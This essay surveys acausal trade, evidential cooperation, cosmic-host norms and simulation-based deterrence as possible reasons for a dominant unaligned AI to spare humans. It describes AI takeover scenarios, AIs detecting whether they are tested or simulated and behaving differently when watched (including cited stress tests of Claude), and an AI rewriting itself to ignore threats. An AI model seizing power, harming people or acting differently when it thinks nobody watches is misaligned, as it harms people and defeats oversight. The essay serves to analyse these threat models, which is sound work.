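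## Cooperation with distant agents one will never meet

An AI that could disarm everyone on Earth still couldn't pay, threaten or communicate with the inhabitants of galaxies too far away for anything it sent to reach. But if it wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, it would benefit if those inhabitants made some. Two related proposals, acausal trade and evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), describe how the AI's own behaviour might affect what it can expect from them.

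### Prediction and correlation

In acausal trade, each party acts on a prediction of the other. Suppose one civilization cares about animals and another about paperclips, and neither can reach the other. The first makes some paperclips because it predicts that the second will look after some animals if and only if the first makes paperclips. The second reasons the same way about the first. They could make these predictions by proving things about each other, as the FairBot programs do.

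ECL doesn't require a detailed model of anyone. Oesterheld introduced the idea in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), using a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter writes to 20 people chosen because they think alike about odd problems. Each can reply C, which gives every other participant $2, or D, which gives the sender $5. They can't communicate, and each cares only about her own money. Each gets $38 if they all reply C and $5 if they all reply D. D pays the sender $5 more whatever the others do, so a causal reasoner sends D. But a participant who treats her own choice as evidence of theirs may expect to get more by sending C. Oesterheld argues that agents across a large universe are in a similar position whenever they can advance each other's goals at little loss to their own.

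A trader needs some assurance that the other side is cooperating, so it gains by learning about its partner. But an agent relying on correlation can lose by learning too much, because once it knows what the others have chosen, its own choice is no longer evidence about them. Commitment races also seem to make little sense under evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), since no agent is adapting to another's demand.

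The distinction between evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) and acausal trade is less sharp than this suggests. A reader commenting on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of answers to common objections, pointed out that the correlation has to hold even after the agent reasons about it. If two agents are alike except that only one has considered ECL, then considering it may have broken the resemblance. The agent needs others who will reach the same conclusion through their own deliberation, and working out who they are looks a lot like mutual prediction. Oesterheld says his proposal may be a special case of acausal trade in which the agents' knowledge directly implies the correlation.

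### When cooperating pays

Let ε be the amount by which an agent's cooperating raises the chance that each of N similar agents cooperates. Let b be what each such act is worth to it, and c what it gives up. For an evidential reasoner, cooperating pays when

εNb > c.

In Hofstadter's game, N is 19, b is $2 and c is $5, so C is the better reply if ε is above 5/38, or about 13%. Sending C brings in an expected $3.80 from the others if ε is 10%, which is less than c, and $7.60 if ε is 20%.

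With more agents, a much smaller ε is enough. Oesterheld notes that if cooperating makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, the agent can expect ten million more cooperators. If each cooperator gave the agent $2, the threshold for ε would be one in 400 million.

Oesterheld compares cooperating with many distant agents, when the chance of influencing any one of them is small, to drawing from a box of a million balls that each have a one in a thousand chance of being blue. If the chances are independent, the box almost certainly contains about a thousand blue balls, and likewise the agent almost certainly influences some of the others. The comparison fails if the influences are linked so that the agent probably influences nobody and has a slight chance of influencing everyone. In that case, cooperating is a wager on a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

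The example with a billion agents is also too generous because a cooperator would need $2 billion to give $2 to each of a billion others. If it can produce only a fixed amount for others, b shrinks as N grows. In a calculation of Oesterheld's, each agent can produce either *u* for itself or *v* for each of *k* others picked at random. If their choices are perfectly correlated, cooperating is better when *kv* > *u*, whatever the population size. With weaker correlation, the condition becomes ε*kv* > *u*. If an agent can give up one unit to produce three for somebody else, ε has to be above one third, even in an infinite universe.

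A small ε can still be enough if a fixed share of all agents want the same things, because help for any of them then counts. In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) imagine an agent deciding whether to cooperate in a population of a million. Ten thousand agents, including the deciding agent, share its values, and the other 990,000 want things it is indifferent to. Each agent can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth divided equally among everyone's values. Each agent that cooperates therefore puts 3 cents towards the deciding agent's values. If the deciding agent cooperates, the probability of cooperation rises by 0.001 for each agent with other values and by 0.002 for each agent that shares its values.

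By the simple condition this is an easy decision, since the strangers contribute an expected $29.70 and the agent gives up only 97 cents. But its cooperating also leads some like-minded agents to stop working full-time on the values they share. If there are M of these others, and ε′ is the agent's influence on each, the condition should be

εNb > c(1 + ε′M).

The right-hand side is about $20.37, so cooperating is still better, but by $9.33 rather than almost $29. The next table varies the two influences.

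| Influence on each stranger (ε) | Influence on each like-minded agent (ε′) | Value of defecting | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00002 | $1.20 | $0.33 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | $3.00 | $3.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | $21.00 | $30.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | $31.00 | $30.63 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | $100.99 | $32.73 |

In the first three rows, the agent has twice as much influence on like-minded agents as on strangers, and cooperating is better once ε is above about 0.0001. Above that threshold, the level of influence hardly matters, as Nguyen and Aldred emphasize, and whether cooperating is better depends on the ratio between the two influences. If ε′ is more than about three times ε, cooperating is never better in this model, however many agents there are.

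Nobody knows what the real ratio is. Nguyen thinks it is favourable enough, but the explainer takes no position. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with others who share their values. His doubt seems especially strong for a paperclip maximizer. The agents most like it may well be other paperclip maximizers, produced by similar mistakes in training, and it gains nothing from evidence that they will make fewer paperclips.

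### Do the partners exist?

A dominant AI could search every galaxy within reach, find nobody, and still have good reason to believe that distant agents exist. Measurements show that space is very nearly flat. Using a simple prior, Nguyen and Aldred estimate a roughly 50% chance that it is infinite, and an infinite universe that is much the same everywhere would contain infinitely many civilizations. Some theories of the early universe, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, also imply a vast number of agents. If none of these is right and the universe is finite, the number of agents depends on how rare intelligent life is. Nguyen and Aldred disagree with each other about whether there would then be enough agents for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) to matter.

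Comparing totals also stops helping an agent choose when it has infinitely many partners. If infinitely many copies of the agent each gain $1, the ordinary total is the same as if each had gained $2. Nguyen and Aldred reply that anyone who cares about everything in an infinite universe faces this problem, and that several theories of infinite value do rank $2 each above $1 each, though none is fully satisfactory.

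Suppose the AI is convinced about the universe but unsure whether to reason evidentially. In the example with a million agents, cooperating gains $9.33 by evidential reasoning and loses $0.97 by causal reasoning. If the AI weights each result by how likely it thinks that theory is to be correct, it should cooperate when it gives evidential reasoning more than about a 9% chance. With ten times as many agents, in the same proportions, a 1% chance would be enough. William MacAskill and colleagues call this the evidentialist's wager. An AI could decline the wager because it doesn't count gains under a theory it thinks is false. Nguyen and Aldred are also uncomfortable relying on it when the chance is very small.

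### Would their choices match an AI's?

Oesterheld doubts that agents correlate only with near-copies. Two agents with completely different goals can use the same decision theory, and so can think about cooperation in the same way. He also considers whether some agents might correlate negatively, so that one agent's cooperation makes the other more likely to defect. A few might, but the members of a large group can't all be strongly negatively correlated with each other, though they can all be positively correlated. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A always does the same as C.

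Distant agents will have different options, and none of those options will be labelled "cooperate". Nguyen and Aldred illustrate their answer to this problem with three agents who reason alike. A can keep $1 or give B $4 by clapping her hands. B can keep $1 or give C $5 by whirring her antenna, and C can keep $2 or give A $7 by stamping her wheel. No two of them can help each other directly, but each can see her choice as keeping or giving. If all three give, A gets $7, B gets $4 and C gets $5.

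This requires each agent's choice to be correlated strongly enough with her benefactor's to justify giving. A should give if doing so raises C's chance of giving by more than one seventh. B should give if it raises A's chance by more than a quarter, and C should give if it raises B's chance by more than 40%, because she gives up $2 to gain $5. If each increase is 30%, C should keep her money. A can work this out too, and then has no reason to give.

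Nguyen and Aldred hope that agents will avoid such complications by making one abstract commitment, to do their best from then on for the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. They expect many kinds of agent to find this commitment natural. One reader was unconvinced by this assumption, which they called a huge crux. Nguyen and Aldred also mention an argument, from unpublished work, that differences between agents' options are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant.

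Further difficulties arise when the agent is an AI. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld grants that AIs may correlate much less with evolved minds than evolved minds do with each other. A superintelligence might also understand evolution and psychology well enough to estimate what share of distant civilizations cooperate without considering its own choice, which would then give it no new evidence. He answers that an AI will probably think about ECL before it knows this much, and should commit itself at that point.

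As with updateless reasoning, timing matters. An AI that first considered ECL after it had become dominant and had a good model of other civilizations would be too late.

### What they could offer

Even a well-correlated partner is useless to an AI that doesn't care what happens where the partner lives. In replies to readers, Nguyen and Aldred accept that ECL assumes some concern for events too distant to affect. An AI whose only goal is a high number in its own reward register has no such concern, so it would gain nothing it wants even if distant agents built vast numbers of registers like its own.

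A paperclip maximizer cares about distant paperclips, but it gains from an exchange only if its partners make more than one tonne of paperclips for each tonne it gives up. Oesterheld's example of a profitable exchange involves an agent that has already removed nearly all the suffering in its region. It can either remove one more unit of suffering or create 100 units of what others value, such as art or happy lives. This agent gains from an exchange because it has almost run out of useful things to do for its own goal, whereas a paperclip maximizer can always make more paperclips.

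An agent that wants a good life for a limited population might be willing to cooperate with a distant paperclip maximizer. It may have little use for its last thousand galaxies, and could turn some of them into paperclips with little regret. In return, it would have to want something in the maximizer's region that the maximizer could supply using few resources. Each would also have to guess correctly what the other was likely to want. Oesterheld thinks that the study of biological and cultural evolution gives some evidence about the values of evolved cooperators. He finds it harder to say how the values of AIs will differ, because nobody knows how civilizations tend to fail when they try to give an AI their values.

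### From distant partners to nearby humans

An AI on Earth that meets all these conditions and decides to cooperate still has no reason to do what humans want. It cooperates by producing whatever its distant partners would want in the region it controls, so humans benefit only if those partners care about them or about beings like them.

The partners also have to care about humans enough, compared with what else the AI could do for them. Suppose 10% of the partners care about humans, and spending one unit of resources on humans is worth 20 to each of those partners. The average benefit per partner is 2. If spending the same unit on a library of scientific discoveries is worth 5 to each of 80% of the partners, the average is 4, and the AI should build the library first. It might then spend resources on humans once the partners had as many libraries as they wanted. Partners who wanted humans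 out of the way would lower the average for humans further, just as hostile visitors lower the return on a reputation for kindness.

An AI might also have reason to help humans regardless of what its distant partners want. In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, which announced his paper, Oesterheld writes that an agent may have reason to help another that can never repay it, because this makes help more likely from agents in a structurally similar position. On this reasoning, an AI might spare humans so that stronger agents elsewhere would help agents like itself. But Oesterheld limits this kind of help to those who take part in superrational cooperation themselves. Other cooperators don't help anyone else as part of this cooperation, so an agent that does so gains no evidence that they will help it. Humans would qualify only to the extent that people, here or on similar planets, cooperate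 with AIs for the same reasons.

Proponents of ECL mostly don't present it as a way to protect people from AI. The main conclusion Nguyen and Aldred draw from Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) is that humans should try hard to make powerful AIs engage in ECL, whether or not the AIs share human values. The benefit would go first to the distant agents whose goals the AIs served. Humans would gain, by their own values, if similar efforts in other civilizations led some distant AI to create things humans would be glad existed, though people on Earth might be dead by then. Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge that this work could take effort away from aligning AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which hosted some ECL research, does not currently count ECL among its research priorities.

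### Acausal normalcy and power

An agent could work out which norms almost all distant civilizations would accept and follow those, which would be more efficient than bargaining with each civilization separately. "Acausal normalcy" is the idea that such norms would resemble ordinary human decency. The most likely candidates concern boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the walls of a home or the border of a country. Very different beings have boundaries and depend on them, so many might agree that nobody should cross another's boundary without consent.

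Agents could use Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem, to settle on such norms by argument, without simulating each other. Call a norm self-supporting if a proof that everyone will follow it would lead everyone to follow it. Suppose it can be proved that everyone will follow a certain norm if that norm is provably self-supporting. The lemma then shows that everyone will follow it. The reasoning looks circular, but the proof takes only a few lines. It shows how agents who already respond to proofs in this way could coordinate, but not that a paperclip maximizer would want to be one of them.

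An AI that respected boundaries would leave the zinc with its owners. Unlike most of the other possibilities, this would protect humans without requiring anyone far away to take a special interest in them. But the idea's proponent strongly suspects that norms about boundaries are not compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically, and does not offer them as a solution to AI safety. Humans have had similar norms for a long time and often break them.

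Differences in power weaken the argument further. A powerless agent would gladly accept a norm against taking from others, but one that knew it was stronger than everyone else would probably have no interest in it. Most agents are somewhere in between, and uncertainty about their rank might make them more willing to accept the norm. But there is no reason to think this would exactly cancel out the effects of greater power, so the resulting norms would more likely favour the strong.

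This objection is weaker against ECL than against the norm on boundaries. An AI that dominates Earth still can't control paperclips outside its reach, so it has something to gain from distant agents. But it has no reason to include the weak in the bargain. Distant agents of similar power could agree to serve each other's goals and leave the weak out, and every member might prefer that agreement to one that also protected its own local humans.

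### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that humans and their AIs probably already live under a cosmic host, which he defines as the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of advanced civilizations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation or a god. His reason is that a host could exist in several independent ways. The universe may be infinite or very large, there may be many universes, this world may be a simulation, or some religion may be true. Humans might also create part of the host by building a superintelligence.

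The host could influence places it doesn't control by using a region it does. Suppose an AI on Earth cares about that distant region, and the host arranges things there according to how it predicts the AI will behave. An AI that understood this would have a reason to act as the host preferred, even though no signal passed between them. This is acausal trade with a much stronger partner. The host might also gain direct power over the AI later, for instance if they came into physical contact.

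Bostrom suggests that the members of the host may have developed norms, either because advanced civilizations come to want similar things or because they coordinate. He sees prudential reasons for humans and their AIs to respect such norms, since the host may treat them better or worse depending on how they behave. He also gives three kinds of moral reason. Cosmic norms might partly constitute morality. If they don't, people may still have duties of deference. For example, a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment may have reason to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to close it. If there are moral truths independent of anyone's wishes, the host has probably understood them better than humans have.

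For an AI with no moral motives, only the prudential reasons count. Bostrom expects superintelligences to recognize and act on these, but adds that some depend on certain kinds of uncertainty, which a better-informed agent may no longer have. An AI that had worked out what the host was like and could do might find that it had nothing to fear.

The host would not necessarily side with humans either. Bostrom warns that it may object to an exclusive concern for human welfare. He suggests that it would care more about how cooperative a new AI was than about the AI's goals, and would prefer an AI whose goals could be satisfied with limited resources. Human values seem to be like this, since most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1% chance of a hundred. The host might therefore have reason to want AIs that share human values. But if most of its members were misaligned AIs that had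 all ended up with the same goal, they might prefer Earth to produce another AI with that goal. Humans can therefore infer very little from the existence of a host about how an AI that obeyed it would treat them.

### How cosmic norms could form

The one detailed critique of Bostrom's argument for a cosmic host breaks it into five assumptions, each dependent on the earlier ones. Advanced civilizations must be rational in some recognizable sense, and some must be able to coordinate on a large scale. They must have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole, those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all five were true would be about a third. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a March 2026 follow-up by the same author,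 reports experiments on language models.

Norms could form through contact, but even at the speed of light a message between civilizations might take thousands of years, so an encounter would be close to a one-shot game rather than a repeated one. Civilizations would meet mainly at the edges of the regions they controlled, and could not easily check what was happening deep inside. They could therefore enforce rules about borders more easily than rules about how an AI treated the people on its home planet, and an AI could keep every agreement with its neighbours while treating those people however it liked.

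A strong civilization might also find it easier to set terms for its weaker neighbours than to govern them, as great powers on Earth often have. The critique reserves the word "norm" for rules that persist because several parties expect each other to comply, so a rule that holds only because one party can impose it with almost no effort is domination. A dominant AI might obey such a rule out of fear, but the rule would serve whoever imposed it and give humans no standing of their own.

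The remaining way to cooperate is through correlation, as in ECL. This works at any distance, but it requires civilizations to reason alike, and the critique considers it the most speculative of the three. Octopuses and dolphins are intelligent but have nothing like human technology, so even successful alien minds may not converge on human ideas of rational choice. Some civilizations might also hide for fear of attack, or sleep for billions of years until a colder universe made computation more efficient, and these would contribute little to any shared norms.

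Humans might hope to bargain with an AI over its creation. Without them, this part of the universe might never contain a superintelligence that followed cosmic norms, so the AI could have a reason to preserve its makers in return. This works only if the AI regards its treatment of its creators as evidence of how AIs elsewhere treat theirs, and cares how those AIs act. A paperclip maximizer has no obvious reason to care how distant AIs treat their makers, unless someone who does care will make paperclips in return.

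### Language models and cosmic norms

The experiments tested whether written instructions could make current language models defer to a cosmic host. The first step was to write constitutions for a future superintelligence. According to the project page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, six simulated delegates proposed amendments to a list of 37 principles modelled on an early constitution from Anthropic. Five delegates represented ethical traditions such as Kantianism and virtue ethics, and the sixth represented the host. A language model then combined the results into two versions, one based on a 10% chance that the host exists and the other on a 90% chance.

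The models read a constitution and chose between answers to 30 moral dilemmas. Language models had written the dilemmas using themes from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. One answer put human welfare first, another put reducing suffering first, and a third followed the host's presumed wishes. Most models answered the dilemmas three times.

Without a constitution, the models rarely sided with the host. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 18% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in 3% to 7%, and GPT-5.1 and 5.4 in at most 11%. The 90% constitution raised Gemini 3 Pro's figure to 35%, while the 10% constitution lowered it to 3%. Claude Opus 4.6's figure hardly changed.

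Another constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only a general principle of choosing policies as if choosing for all similar agents. It had a larger effect than the 90% constitution on several models.

| Model | Change under the 90% constitution | Change under the constitution about policies alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 points | +25 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 points | +26 points |
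| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 points | +20 points |

This is some evidence that the Gemini models were responding to the decision theory and not just to talk of the cosmos. On a separate set of questions about Newcomb's problem, the 90% constitution also raised the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro favoured evidential over causal reasoning by 29 points. It had the opposite effect on OLMo, so OLMo's deference to the host may not have come from following the argument. Another possible explanation for the larger effect in the table is that the 90% constitution, unlike the shorter one, gave strict priority to preventing severe suffering, which sometimes ruled out the host's answer.

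The samples are small: three runs through 30 dilemmas give 90 answers, so the 3-point change in Claude Opus 4.6 amounts to about three answers, and repeated answers to the same dilemma are not independent. The models are also no longer the newest, and Gemini had already changed between versions 3 and 3.1. More importantly, the models were choosing between answers to stories and had nothing to lose by deferring, so their answers are poor evidence of what a dominant AI would give up for agents it could never meet.

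The results show that deference to distant agents can compete with concern for people. With the 90% constitution, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the answer that favoured human welfare 18 points less often than without one. Most of that drop went to answers that favoured reducing suffering, and only 4 points went to the host's answer. In one dilemma about trillions of suffering simulated minds, a version of Qwen3 that reasons at length before answering used the logic of ECL to argue against the host's answer, on the grounds that similar agents everywhere would destroy the basis for cooperating with one another if they treated suffering as acceptable collateral damage.

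## The possibility of a stronger agent, met later or running a simulation

Even a selfish agent might follow a version of the golden rule: treat the weaker as you would have the stronger treat you. The rule can benefit the agent only if a stronger agent may exist, can learn how it acted, and will treat it accordingly. The inequality for later encounters implies that a reputation with such a stranger is seldom worth much. It might be worth more in two cases. In the first, every agent that could meet a stronger one adopts the rule, so the stronger agent is probably following it too. In the second, the stronger agent is already watching, because it runs the simulation in which the weaker agent lives.

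Some writers in the LessWrong community even call cooperation with the weak optimal. They argue that a strong agent that helps the weak joins an alliance that contains many agents stronger than itself and probably has more members than any other. One reader replied that powerful people do not negotiate like this, and saw no reason why rational non-humans would. Nobody has counted the members of any such alliance, so these writers need some other reason to expect the strong to join.

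### The older brother

In Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, an AI wakes up near the centre of a galaxy more than two billion years ago. It calculates that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence in the universe, and that any other even a few days older would be invincible. It therefore simulates the oldest superintelligence to negotiate its surrender, and threatens to ruin whole regions of space unless it gets fair terms. The simulated elder replies that it is frightened too, because it had the same evidence when it woke up and also concluded that it was probably not the oldest.

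The elder describes two civilizations a thousand light years apart. An AI created in one cannot know whether the other has produced an AI in the last thousand years. Both AIs therefore have reason to adopt the same policy: the stronger protects the weaker one's values, or at least lets it keep its own star system.

How much the AIs gain from the agreement depends on how they value resources. Suppose each has an even chance of being the stronger, and the stronger can either take everything or leave the other a tenth. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount expects half of everything either way. If value grows only with the square root of the amount, leaving a tenth raises each AI's expected value from 0.5 to 0.63. One reader of the story pointed out that a paperclip maximizer would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to the certainty of half. It would gain from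 the agreement only if war was wasteful, or if the two AIs could put some resources to better use together.

The elder then makes a demand on behalf of species that have not yet built an AI. It would never have existed if another AI had destroyed its makers before they built it, so it vows to destroy any AI that would not have spared them. The younger AI agrees to leave alone every species that might one day produce a superintelligence. This would protect humans from AIs built elsewhere, but it would do much less to protect them from their own. Once that AI exists, killing its makers cannot prevent it from existing, so the agreement would cover them only because they might build another.

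### Why the strongest of all would comply

Alexander argues that the strongest agent does not know it is the strongest when it chooses its policy. If every agent knew its rank, the strongest would have nobody to fear and no reason to follow the rule. The second-strongest would foresee this and expect nothing in return for its own restraint. The same reasoning would continue down the ranks, much as it does from town to town in the chain-store paradox.

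A small model shows how much ignorance this takes. Two AIs each rule over weaker beings, and each can bind itself to the rule at a total sacrifice of *c*. If the weaker AI has bound itself, and the stronger one has too, the stronger spares the weaker, which is worth *b* to it. Let *k* be the chance that the stronger AI learns its rank before it binds itself, in which case it doesn't bind itself. An AI that has learned nothing is the weaker one with probability 1/(2 − *k*), and the other has then bound itself with probability 1 − *k*. The rule is worth adopting when

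*b*(1 − *k*)/(2 − *k*) > *c*.

| Chance that the stronger AI learns its rank in time (*k*) | Being spared must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times the sacrifice |
| 50% | 3 times |
| 90% | 11 times |
| 99% | 101 times |

The AI in the story binds itself within milliseconds, so its case is close to the one in the first row. An AI that searched before deciding would know more. If it began 90% sure that a stronger agent existed, and its search had a 99% chance of finding such an agent, finding nobody would lower the probability to about 8%. If the search had only a one in a thousand chance of missing such an agent, the probability would drop below 1%.

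### Other rules a stronger agent might reward

Several readers of the story thought that its AIs would settle on a less gentle rule. One proposed killing every younger AI, and every species that might build one, to prevent rivals. Another replied that this would be fatal if the killer later met an older AI whose light had not yet reached it. A third suggested that an AI should make peace with the AIs it meets but conquer any species that has not yet built one, as established firms might collude to keep newcomers out. This policy seems at least as stable as the rule in the story, because an AI that enforced the gentler rule would have to fight AIs that had gained resources by conquest, and it might lose.

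The terms between two AIs would also depend on their weapons. If the weaker one could ruin most of the stronger one's star systems, they might divide resources almost equally. If neither could destroy resources quickly, the stronger one could take them.

*The Hour I First Believed*, which Alexander published on April Fools' Day, extends the agreement to all possible universes. Superintelligences that can never meet work out what the others value, and all replace their own values with a weighted average. If two AIs would win a war against each other with probabilities of 60% and 40%, their values would get weights of 60 and 40. But Alexander suggests that the members might give the weak more weight than this, as in counterfactual mugging, because each of them could have been weak. The pact would then aim at the greatest total welfare of everyone willing to join, which is what utilitarians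 think morality requires. Humans might get provisional membership. If they did what the pact required in a universe the superintelligences could not reach, the superintelligences could simulate them as they died and reward them in the simulation.

Alexander says that joining is always better in purely selfish terms, so every sane superintelligence would join. This is plausible only if members are weighted by strength. An AI with 99% of the combined strength of two members would then get 99% of the weight. Under equal weights it would get only half, so it would do better to stay out, unless it chose as if it did not know its strength. Weighting by strength would also give humans with no power no weight, except through members that cared about them.

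### Nelson's promise and anthropic capture

A search of the universe cannot rule out a simulator. In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested that humans exploit this. In his example, a rogue AI wants to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the Earth into computers to do it, which would kill everyone. Humans can no longer stop it. Years earlier, they publicly promised that if they ever built a friendly AI, they would have it simulate the rogue AI they might have built instead, giving the simulated AI the same observations the real one would have. They would switch off the simulated AI if it tried to destroy humanity, and let it finish its calculation if it held back. The real AI has read about this promise and cannot tell whether it is real or simulated.

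Nelson's blog posts, including *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), give a numerical example. Taking over without regard for people is worth 1 to the AI if the world is real and 0 if it is simulated. Taking over but leaving people reasonably free is worth 0.999 in either case. The second option is therefore better for the AI if it puts the probability of a simulation above one in a thousand.

The philosopher Adam Elga had considered a human version in 2004. Dr Evil learns that his enemies have made a duplicate of him, which they will torture unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender in case he is the duplicate, but was not entirely comfortable with this. Nelson thought that neither he nor his readers would ever accept such reasoning, though an AI might. He admitted that the AI might destroy the world before considering that it might be in a simulation, or that its makers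 might have programmed it to assume its world was real. He thought the plan would probably fail but was worth trying given the stakes.

Nelson was drawing on Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom explains in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that the argument shows only that at least one of three possibilities is true: almost no civilizations survive until they can simulate their ancestors, almost none of those that survive choose to do so, or people with experiences like ours are almost certainly living in simulations. An AI could accept the argument and still believe that its world was real if, for example, it thought that species like humans nearly always lose control to their AIs.

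Bostrom later called the effect that such beliefs might have on an AI "anthropic capture". An AI that wants forty-five virtual paperclips can have them in a simulation as easily as anywhere else, so if it thinks it is probably simulated, it will mostly care about what the simulators would reward. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may act as if the world were certainly real, because it could make vastly more in a real universe than in a simulated one.

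### One planet for ten

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, offers the insatiable AI a payment outside the simulation. He proposes that if humans align a superintelligence and settle much of the universe, they should simulate many societies on the verge of building AI and watch what unaligned AIs do after taking over. To earn the reward, an AI has to prevent other dangerous AIs but otherwise leave people alone, and rewrite itself so that it can never harm them. If it does, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, it gets at most a server to run on.

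Suppose a real AI gives up one planet by leaving Earth to humans, and let *p* be its probability of being in such a simulation. If it values planets in proportion to their number, sparing humans is worthwhile when the expected payment of 10*p* planets is greater than the expected loss of 1 − *p*. This is true when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. The AI doesn't need an unusual decision theory, because if it is in the simulation, its behaviour there causes the payment. A causal reasoner would therefore accept the deal, even though it would reject acausal trade.

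The AI also has to bind itself early. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) warns that an agent's belief in simulators could fade as time passes and none intervene. Matolcsi expects this to happen as the AI spreads through space, because simulators would seem less and less likely to simulate such a large world. He therefore requires the AI to rewrite itself while it is still unsure whether it is in a simulation, and counts any attempt to test whether the world is real as a breach.

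Matolcsi would give ten planets to an AI that left everyone alive, and would deduct from this in proportion to the number of people it killed. He would still give two planets if it left only some people alive and free, and up to ten more for improving life on Earth in ways that its inhabitants did not mind. He accepts that the deductions would do little to limit deaths during the takeover. If a deadly weapon raised an AI's chance of winning the universe by a tenth of a percentage point, it would gain far more than ten planets by using it.

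The AI may also be giving up more than one planet. Using Earth as a factory might let it start spreading through space sooner, and the philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that each year's delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for alien competitors, Matolcsi raises the loss to at most one part in a hundred million, and thinks people would willingly give up ten times as much to save their families. The threshold for *p* would then still be 1/11.

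An AI that wanted only to survive might accept harder terms. Matolcsi proposes guaranteeing a simulated AI's survival if it hands power to a successor aligned with humans, and giving it a 50% chance if it keeps power but spares them. Suppose that in the real world the AI would certainly survive if it kept power and would have a 99% chance if it handed power over. It should then hand power over if it thinks the probability that it is in a simulation is above about 2%.

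### Whether the AI could tell

Soares had objected to several earlier versions of the idea in 2022, partly because he thought a superintelligence would know when it had reached the real world. That world would contain far more computing power than any simulation humans could build, and would be the first in which the AI found a convincing account of where it came from. The AI could also solve problems whose answers are easy to check but hard to find, or see whether the stock market reacted to its trades as only a market full of real people would.

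Matolcsi agrees that people today could not fool a superintelligence. But the simulators he imagines would have the resources of many galaxies and their own superintelligences to help them, while the AI inside the simulation would be only just clever enough to take over a planet. The simulators could give it the answers to hard calculations, interfere with its senses or, if necessary, use a real planet under a false sky.

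*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) supports part of this reply. Developers can build simulations that at least some AI agents, such as one that trades in financial markets, cannot distinguish from the domain they care about. Such an agent might know all about these simulations and still be unsure whether it is in one. But a trading program receives only a narrow stream of data, while an AI that controls the Earth could look for evidence wherever it liked. That AI would be similarly unsure only if it decided before it had looked very far, as Matolcsi's rules require.

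The simulators' scruples could help an AI tell whether it is in one of their simulations. Matolcsi insists that they create only beings that will end up glad to exist. An AI that found its life a constant misery could infer that no simulator who followed this rule had made it, and that it was therefore free to kill everyone.

### Simulators with other wishes

Soares also asked why simulators would reward an AI for being kind to humans. They might equally reward it for pursuing its own goals efficiently, or for filling the universe with molecular corkscrews. Matolcsi answered that an AI would first think of whoever had the most reason to simulate Earth at this moment, which would be the civilization that grew out of it. That civilization might be run by humans or by an AI that had defeated them, but he thinks the humans would have at least as much reason to run such simulations. He published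 the proposal partly so that AIs would read it and find evidence that some people intend to carry it out.

An AI might still suspect that other simulators exist. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the possibility that a hostile superintelligence could run simulations of a predictive AI to influence what it predicts. Let *n* be the share of simulators that would give an AI ten planets for sparing humans, minus the share that would give it as much for doing the opposite. The condition for sparing humans becomes 10*np* > 1 − *p*.

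| Net share of simulators that pay for sparing humans (*n*) | Probability of a simulation must be above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 91% |
| 0 or less | no probability is enough |

Habdank (2026) notes in *A testable framework for AI alignment* that believing one lives in a simulation does not by itself make anyone kind. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people who may be living in one should, other things being equal, be more entertaining, live more for today and care less about others. Habdank would therefore teach AIs a worldview in which the simulation has a definite purpose. In this worldview, the simulation's maker uses human lives as training data and would end the world, and the AI with it, if humans stopped producing anything useful. Habdank offers this as a hypothesis to test and does not claim it is true.

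Some evidence suggests that such a belief could affect an AI's behavior. Habdank cites stress tests in which Claude behaved better after concluding that it was in a test than after concluding that the scenario was real. But a model has good reason to suspect that its developers are testing it, because they often are. An AI that had taken over the world would have much weaker reason to suspect that it was in a simulation, and the same tests suggest that it would behave worse if it decided that the world was real.

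### Threats and circular payments

According to Soares, an LDT agent ignores threats, because giving in would attract more of them. He had in mind a plan to make huge numbers of miserable copies of an AI unless it surrendered half the universe. Another LessWrong reader had made a related objection to Nelson's proposal, in which simulators switch off an AI that misbehaves. Before looking at the outside world, the rogue AI could rewrite itself so that it could not understand such threats, and the simulators would then find that their threat had no effect. Someone replied that this fails against simulators who would carry out the threat anyway.

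Matolcsi rejects torture on moral grounds and says he is offering the AI a trade that leaves it better off. This seems right for the paperclip maximizer, which gets ten planets it would not otherwise have had and would lose them by blinding itself to the offer. The offer to an AI that wants to survive is less clearly a trade, because the simulators would switch off an uncooperative one at least three times out of four. Matolcsi argues that even this AI gains from being created, since it would otherwise not have existed. An AI that counted every copy of itself could reply that the simulators created most of the copies only to put pressure on it.

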